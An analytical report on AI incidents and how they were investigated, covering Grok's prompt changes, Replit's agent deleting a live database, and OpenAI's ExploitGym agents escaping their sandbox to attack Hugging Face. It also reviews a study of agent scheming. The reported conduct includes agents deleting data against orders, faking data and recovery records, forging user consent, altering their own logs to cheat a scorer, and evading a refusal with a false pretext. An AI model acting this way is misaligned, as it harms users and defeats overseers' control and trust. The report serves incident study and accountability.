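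On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Someone who asked about a baseball player's salary got an answer about the killing of white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. Late the next day xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on the 14th someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee.

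Two computer scientists had already suspected that someone had edited the prompt, because that is the fastest way to change a chatbot's output. xAI confirmed the edit in a statement, giving the time it was made and saying that it had bypassed code review. The company did not name the employee responsible or give a motive. Platformer noted that Musk often shares claims about the persecution of white South Africans and that he had not commented on who made the change.

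xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, stop employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

A worse failure followed less than two months later. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "significantly" improved Grok. According to PBS, the company added instructions to Grok's public prompt that weekend, telling it to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". A bipartisan group of senators and House members wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

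xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, did not blame the changes to the public prompt. It blamed an update to some upstream code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which brought back a set of old instructions. To find the harmful ones, the engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and testing whether the bad behaviour goes away. They identified three passages. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

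A chatbot instructed to match the tone of a thread and continue the conversation will tend to write a hateful reply when someone tags it in a hateful thread. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

The explanation is plausible, and the sudden start of the outburst supports it. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes a researcher, Messing, who considers whether Grok's training data had been growing more hateful as X relaxed its moderation, but could not tell without seeing the data. A gradual change in the data would not explain why Grok changed so much after one update.

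Copying the tone of a thread cannot be the whole explanation, because Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting. The instruction about giving offence may account for those, or the model may have had a tendency that the old instructions brought out. xAI published the conclusions of its experiments but not the outputs, so outsiders could not check which lines of the instructions produced which replies. On 9 July, Musk had put more of the blame on users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

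The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse. It points out that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them, and that xAI disclosed little about its training data or methods. Musk had openly said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". The old code may well have caused the outburst, but xAI had also been deliberately pushing the model in roughly that direction.

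The July account also casts doubt on the remedies from May. Publishing the main prompt helps less if other code can add instructions to it. xAI had also promised constant monitoring, but by its own timeline, the update stayed live for 16 hours, and engineers noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. On 21 July, the lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place.

In another statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July, xAI described two problems with Grok 4, its newest model. When someone asked for its surname, Grok searched the web because it had none, found posts about the "MechaHitler" episode and gave that name as its answer. When someone asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Outsiders had already seen the searches for Musk's views in Grok's visible reasoning. xAI added that Grok was trying to align itself with the company,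 and it changed the prompts again.

### Replit and the live database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs code based on users' descriptions in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent made changes anyway and deleted the production database, which holds a live app's real records.

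The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. This was false, and he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also restores database changes. Lemkin also alleged that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. Programmers normally work on a separate development database, so that a mistake destroys only test data. On Replit, the agent could reach the live data while it was still building the app. SaaStr's staff had not realised that development and production shared one database.

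Replit introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, improved its rollback system and built a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking the live code. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the separation was still in beta testing when Replit described it in a blog post. The separation is now standard, and according to Replit's current documentation, the published app uses the production database while the editor keeps using the development one.

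Separating the databases limits the damage, but an agent can still ignore a code freeze and destroy the development copy. The planning-only mode comes closer to solving the original problem because the user no longer has to rely on a written instruction. Lemkin concluded that users should know exactly what data an agent can touch.

Lemkin had publicly posted most of the Replit story as it happened, before Masad wrote about it. Masad mainly added confirmation that the platform had allowed the deletion, which a customer could only infer. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

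SaaStr wrote that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, but this does not identify a cause. A language model asked to explain its mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it has any information about what went wrong. The same caution applies to Grok, which in May gave a social scientist a description of the change to its prompt, along with the supposed text. Platformer refused to rely on it. The company's logs are much better evidence.

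### Amazon's Kiro and two Meta systems

The question in Amazon's case is which of two causes was to blame. Atherton lists the company's coding agent, Kiro, as reportedly implicated in a 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer in mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, use Cost Explorer to track their spending. According to press reports in early 2026, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it decided to delete and rebuild the environment.

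Amazon disputed that account. It blamed human error in setting access permissions too broadly, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with an engineer typing commands by hand. After the incident, it required a second person to review access to live systems.

Both explanations can be true. Broad permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent, if the reports are right, decided to carry it out. Under the AI Incident Database's but-for test, those permissions do not rule out Kiro as a cause. The test depends on whether an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment, and most engineers would presumably have hesitated. The agent's logs and the record of who approved its plan would do much to settle this.

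Replit's failure also involved excessive access, which Masad treated as a fault in an AI product. Amazon treated excessive access as proof that AI was not the problem, but it sells both Kiro and the cloud service, so it has an obvious interest in blaming a setting.

Atherton dates Incident 1471 to 18 March 2026 and describes advice from an internal agent at Meta that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who were not authorised to see it. The agent only gave advice, so somebody had to act on it, which makes a human part of the causal chain, as at Kenwood High School. The agent may have given a wrong answer, which would call for a better agent, or a correct answer to a question that left out something important, which would call for better checks on changes to access. To tell which, an investigator would need the employee's question, the agent's reply and the change that followed,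 all of which are in Meta's own systems.

The other Meta case, Incident 1510, concerns a support bot that reportedly enabled attackers to take over high-profile Instagram accounts in May 2026. A support service has to be able to return locked accounts to their owners, and attackers want to use that ability to get into other people's accounts. The takeovers were misuse by the attackers, but they were also a malfunction if Meta intended the bot to give accounts only to their owners, as it surely did.

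The attackers may have persuaded the language model to skip a check it was supposed to carry out, or ordinary software may have changed the account details without any check. The result looks the same to a user who has lost an account, but Meta could tell which happened by comparing the conversations with the log of account changes. The answer would show whether other companies' support bots are likely to have the same weakness.

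### Failures since the summer of 2026

Failures like Replit's have kept occurring with other companies' products. The AI Incident Database's page *AI agent systems* lists several deletions among the records added after July 2026. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI startup founder. The same model reportedly deleted a software engineer's production database during what was meant to be local testing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reportedly reset another live database, and the company's coding tool, Claude Code, reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files and their version history.

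A coding agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 reportedly took down a live web portal and then fabricated records of the recovery. If the report is accurate, the people trying to restore the service had to deal with false information as well as the outage, as Lemkin did in the Replit case.

Other recent failures involve personal data. Instinct, an AI personal assistant, reportedly sent an email from an investor's account without her approval. It also reportedly summarised another user's stored emails after she had disconnected it from her Google account. Meta's Muse agent reportedly gave out a seller's home address in Toronto and arranged a pickup he did not expect.

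Many of these records rest on one user's post. The AI Incident Database attributes the Claude Opus 5 and Claude Code cases to Reddit users, and the Claude Code case has only one report. A user can document the instruction, the command and the missing files, but cannot tell whether the company had just changed the model or whether many other people lost files that week.

OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to external hosts in 53 instances. Such an exact count probably comes from someone searching logs, since the affected users would be unlikely to find one another or even notice that their images had been posted. This suggests how much developers could add to other incident records.

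When an agent combines several companies' products, one developer may not be able to explain the whole failure. In the Replit case, one company supplied the agent and hosted the database. But in April 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose customers include car rental businesses. The record lists Anysphere as the developer of the coding tool, Cursor, and also implicates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the interface of a hosting company, Railway. A full account would need information from Anthropic as well as from Anysphere, which could explain what instructions Cursor gave the model, and Railway, which could explain why its interface accepted the command.

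### What the companies chose to publish

OpenAI and xAI both published enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. Replit quickly admitted a fault in its product, but its first published account was mostly about the repair.

| Account | Time from failure to account | What it disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | About a week for the detailed account | New training signal, testers' doubts, steps in the review | How much each change contributed |
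| xAI on Grok, May | Nearly two days | Time of the change, breach of review rules | Who changed the prompt and why |
| xAI on Grok, July | About three days | Wording of the harmful instructions, hours live | Outputs of the experiments, training data |
| Replit | A few days | Agent's access to live data, planned repairs | Why the agent ran the command |

Of the four accounts, only OpenAI's describes a decision by people who had been warned. This makes it more useful than a list of bugs, because other companies also have to decide what to do when staff dislike a model that scores well. xAI's July account has the advantage of giving the wording of the instructions, so another developer can test them in a different model, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the April training run.

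In all four cases, users saw the failure before the company explained it. A model that becomes slightly worse at medical questions, or slightly more willing to agree with a bad plan, may never attract enough complaints to make a company investigate, let alone publish an account. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected people to find the changes fairly subtle.

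## AI agents that went beyond the limits of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. No customers were using the agents, and OpenAI thought it had cut the test computers off from the internet. The AI Incident Database normally leaves out failures that occur only in testing, but these agents attacked a real company outside the test. Models from Anthropic and Meta also acted on real outside systems during tests that summer.

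The Hugging Face break-in is also a rare case in which outsiders studied the agents' logs. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a particular weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and without permission to contact the others.

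METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but for the test OpenAI had turned off that model's filters against hacking.

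Two months earlier, on 12 May, an agent sent the first message to other agents during a training run, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first unintended internet access followed on 26 May. The agents used a shared internal service as a message board and had overloaded it by 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The company then restarted its tests, and by 8 July a stuck agent had set up a new board and asked for help.

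METR found that about 1,200 agents used the new board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly took part.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another noted that its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything.

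On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). By Hugging Face's count, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 automated actions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The company says the agents accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

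By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July a security alert led the company to investigate, and that same day the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

### Impossible tasks and an imagined examiner

OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

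(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = about 47

METR notes that ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into as specified. Both figures may be right. The developers count a task as impossible if the given weakness does not lead to the flag, but OpenAI's scoring accepted a flag obtained in any way. A model could therefore "solve" some impossible tasks by another route.

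The agents did not know this. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any task, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate, including by altering the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it had. All the alterations it found were small and obvious tests.

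METR concludes that this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents aimed to find other runs of ExploitGym there and learn from them how the scorer worked.

OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, calling agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver". It also acknowledges that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. METR's explanation fits those agents better, since they already had the answer and did not need to look it up.

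How to prevent this behavior depends on what the agents were trying to do. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were mostly trying to get them. But if they were trying to satisfy a scorer on a task they could not do honestly, they needed a way to report that the task was broken and stop. OpenAI now plans to reward its models in training for doing that, which is consistent with METR's diagnosis on this point.

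### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work on site at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method finds attackers whether or not they were typical. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board for any purpose, partly overlapping with the first set. The investigators then traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimate from this that the combined set of roughly 1,300 transcripts covers a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable,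 but they describe only agents that found the board, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started.

The account of the agents' reasoning is less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had other AI agents read them, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR reported that one of these reading agents missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, when one agent in the attack disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, the agent summarising it did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR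 noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to it, but could not rule this out.

METR could have avoided some of this by using a different company's model, but any model would still have selected which of the millions of words people saw. The finding about motive has support beyond the summaries, since METR quotes agents discussing the scorer in their reasoning and OpenAI describes the same preoccupation. But OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, so the two reports are not fully independent.

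OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in their private version, and cut details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This helps readers see where most of the important gaps are.

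The limits on scope are more serious. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. This left out the first message boards in May and most of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, and not to examine how the behaviour arose in training.

In late July, before these terms were public, METR had described what a full investigation would need, as The Decoder reports. The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of it:

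| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with small gaps in many of them |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

METR had also acknowledged that a narrower first investigation could get basic facts to the public sooner, and this one did, with a report only six weeks after the attack ended.

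### The warnings OpenAI missed

The public has only OpenAI's account of the months before July and of the causes in training. OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the investigators' report is 91, according to Fortune (2026). METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

Several of those claims embarrass OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe. In late May, about seven weeks before the alert that exposed the attack, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the overloaded service in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance, so they treated the problem as an ordinary security issue, fixed it and restarted the tests. OpenAI also reports that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the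 main model. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. It might have stopped the attack. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence that the software would catch the next attack, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to make the software better at spotting such behaviour.

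The company similarly says that in a later experiment, the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is good for customers, but less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds.

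OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it gives a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during training or testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

### Anthropic, Meta and a British test

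By late July, Anthropic had also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's summary in The Decoder. METR had already catalogued dozens of other incidents across the industry. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic's disclosures as Incident 1627.

The best-documented of the other cases comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. From 26 July, agents in its hacking tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Many reportedly involved trying to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. The institute detected and contained the activity and found no real-world harm.

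The tester was a government body with no product to protect, and it published a technical report on a failure in its own tests. That is better evidence than a developer's account of its own model. But 17 out of 19 is not enough to conclude that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model. That would require knowing the number of runs for each model and whether both had the same tasks, tools and time.

It is also a borderline incident under the database's rules. If the institute's monitoring was part of the system, a built-in safeguard contained the problem, which usually does not count as an incident. But the monitoring did not keep the agents away from real people, and a developer who accepted the code could have passed it on to others, so "near harm" seems the right label.

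The AI Incident Database also has a record from August of a Meta model that reportedly exploited a weakness in a real outside service during a hacking test. The record has only three reports attached.

These cases suggest that the problem went beyond one badly built sandbox at OpenAI. In hacking tests, capable models work with real software, are told to break things and often run without the usual filters. An agent that reaches the internet during such a test already has the skills and instructions to do damage. These conditions also make the tests a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

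### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. Whether OpenAI also had to report the attack under the state's frontier model law is a separate question.

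OpenAI's own report supports part of this case, since the company has admitted that it missed warnings and that its monitors were not running. To prove "entirely foreseeable", the state would also have to show what OpenAI's managers knew before July. The late-May sighting will presumably be central to that.

The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's timeline, its own alert came first, and it then notified Hugging Face. Emails between the two companies should settle this.

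The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. Some of the undisclosed cases may have been less serious than break-ins. For example, an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count as a loss of control, but most databases would leave it out. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the undisclosed cases were without a description of each one, and the state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the details.

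OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Anthropic and Meta cases give him some support, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI's promises about its own safeguards were misleading.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, about the value of METR's free use of OpenAI's models during its investigation. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently. The state also wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would probably matter more to the company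 than the penalty.

### Who should investigate

Congress reacted within days. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and incident reporting.

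A kill switch would have done little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and began to do so once it noticed them. Until then, it did not know they needed stopping, and audits and reporting are more likely than a kill switch to reveal that. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that include incident reporting and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

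Other critics want an independent body to investigate serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, point out that the only people known to have examined the break-in did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent." They propose a federal body with power to compel documents and testimony, modelled on the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents. In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

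In a footnote to its report, METR says that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It writes that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would not have to consider how its report might affect future invitations.

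Legal powers do not guarantee better evidence. METR got about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, by asking for them, while California issued subpoenas and, by its own account, received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court may order OpenAI to hand over more, but that can take years. An accident board would need the right to see logs promptly, staff who could interpret them, and a rule requiring companies to preserve them.

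In aviation, the NTSB can demand evidence after a crash, while NASA's voluntary programme gathers pilots' reports of near misses. METR's fear of discouraging disclosure applies mostly to near misses, which a company can keep to itself. It is a weaker argument against compulsory investigation of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

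## Collections of agent misbehaviour from users and evaluators

Few agent failures are reported to law enforcement. A programmer whose coding agent ignores an instruction is more likely to post a screenshot on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank whose study the OECD's monitor filed as a single incident, collects such posts through its Loss of Control Observatory. METR keeps a much smaller catalogue, based on its own tests and AI companies' disclosures. Both collections include many cases that would never have made the news.

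### What the Observatory looks for

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals". The AI system must be pursuing something its user, deployer or developer did not intend and hiding that it is doing so. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from experiments, and critics thought some of these had pushed the models into it. The three researchers wanted examples from ordinary use.

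Their count covers more than scheming, however. They call behaviour "scheming-related" if it resembles scheming, might lead to it or could help researchers understand it. Either misalignment or concealment is enough on its own. For example, an agent that deletes a folder against orders and then openly reports it would qualify.

The Observatory looks for share links and screenshots as evidence. A share link opens a copy of a conversation that the user cannot doctor, because it is on the chatbot company's own website. A screenshot can show an agent working in a command line, which a share link cannot, but it is easy to crop or fake and may leave out what the user asked for. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need structured information such as the user's prompts to understand why an agent caused harm.

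### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers processed posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in four stages:

1. Software searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a share link. The more than 1,000 search terms ranged from "without permission" to "skynet". This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model threw out posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep anything borderline, and it kept 183,420.
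3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts from real-world use a score of at least 5.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents, and studied the most interesting ones individually.

The paper calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but many presumably show something else, such as a meme or a headline. Fewer than one in 200 posts reached the cut-off of 5.

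| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation is still plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with scheming-related behaviour the likelier explanation, but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
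| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the minimum for inclusion, so raising the cut-off by one point would have reduced the total from 698 to 182. The scale also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so an incident that scored 7 may be worse than one that scored 5, or just better documented.

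To test the scoring, the researchers had two experts and nine language models rate the same 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, scoring 0.77.

That is a good result, but 52 hand-picked posts cannot reveal a rare error, and rare errors matter when almost every post is irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just one irrelevant post in 400, the result would be:

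183,420 ÷ 400 = about 460 false reports

That is about half of the 895. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should help. People could check a random sample of the 895 to measure how much it helps.

The researchers merged posts well in the most famous case, that of Summer Yue's inbox, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts and was counted once. They did less well with Replit. Software had put five posts about Replit's agent into one group, and a review then split them into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, one of the five is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents, and two are later reports of events already in the group.

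One of those events, the deletion of a production database during a code freeze, appears to be the one that happened to Jason Lemkin in July 2025, three months before the study period began. Three extra entries hardly change a total of 698. But the monthly figures apparently use the date of the post, not the event, and the review did not cover groups of only two posts.

### Four cases

The only incident to score 8 involved matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib's code, and Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post naming him and accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice".

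The evidence for this incident is unusually good because little of it depends on screenshots. The agent's blog post was public, Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. Outsiders have to trust that the owner released all of the instructions.

In another case, Claude was working on a website and wrote itself a message of approval: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy". It then deployed the site, which deleted files, and told the user that the message had come from them. This looks like forged consent, though the model may have written the user's next line by mistake and then treated it as real. A screenshot probably isn't enough to tell which happened, but the full log might help.

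An agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a bug in a dashboard, then invented data to make the fix look successful. According to the user's post, which Common Dreams (2026) reproduced, the agent later said it had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry". As with the Replit agent that supposedly panicked, this explanation is weak evidence of the cause, although the invented data is much better evidence that something went wrong.

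The last case is harder to classify. Claude Code asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a YouTube video, and Gemini refused. Claude Code then rewrote the request to present the job as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. The false pretext went against Google's intentions for Gemini and presumably Anthropic's for Claude, but the user got the transcript they wanted and may not have minded.

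Most of the 698 incidents did little lasting damage. In two of the exceptions, Claude Code deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' work, and Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive after being told to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions, rather than hidden goals, may have caused the worst losses. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Common Dreams that companies market these tools for tasks "they're not well suited to perform". If he is right, many of the cases are evidence of poor products rather than scheming.

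### What the fivefold rise means

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same time, the number of posts that passed pre-screening rose from 31,159 to about 53,450, or 1.7-fold. Dividing one by the other allows for the growth in posts on the subject:

4.9 ÷ 1.7 = about 2.9

A post on the subject was therefore nearly three times as likely to yield a credible incident at the end of the study as at the beginning. The researchers' statistical tests show that the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also compared it with the rise in negative posts about AI in general, which grew even less, by about 1.3 times.

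This is still not a rate of misbehaviour. A rate would require the number of tasks that people gave to agents, which the Observatory doesn't have. If, to use invented numbers, people ran one million agent tasks in the first period and five million in the last, the rates would be:

65 ÷ 1 million = 65 per million tasks

319 ÷ 5 million = about 64 per million tasks

The count rose almost fivefold, but if use of the agents grew as much, the agents would have become no worse. Dividing the count by the number of posts does not correct for growth in use, because posts don't measure use. Common Dreams was therefore wrong to report that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often".

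The use of agents almost certainly grew. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new models for agents during the study. Agents also leave clearer evidence than chatbots. A command line that shows an order not to delete files, followed by a deletion, is more likely to score 5 than a chat in which the model seems evasive. The share of credible posts could therefore rise just because people switched from chatbots to agents.

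Most of the people who post are software developers, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), so they are not typical users either. They post only if they notice the behaviour, think it worth sharing and are free to share their work. Yue's story broke during the last 32 days of the study and may have encouraged others to post about their own agents.

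Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the rise could reflect more agents, heavier use or a change in what people report, and that estimating a model's tendency to scheme would require knowing how often it could have schemed but did not. They also think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users don't notice incidents or don't report them. They are surely right, but an undercount doesn't show whether agents have become more likely to misbehave.

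They say in response to concerns about faked evidence that the scoring model marks down jokes, advertising and doubtful context, but that some inauthentic posts may remain. They compare their collection to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report reactions to medicines. Nobody can vouch for every report, but the reports are still useful together. Such schemes use patients' reports to decide what to investigate rather than to calculate how common a problem is. The comparison is fair, and it suggests using the posts in the same way.

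They also found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. Press bias explains part of the gap, but the database also requires harm or near harm, which the Observatory does not. If an agent makes a forbidden change to code and the programmer reverses it a minute later, only the Observatory would count it.

### July's "record"

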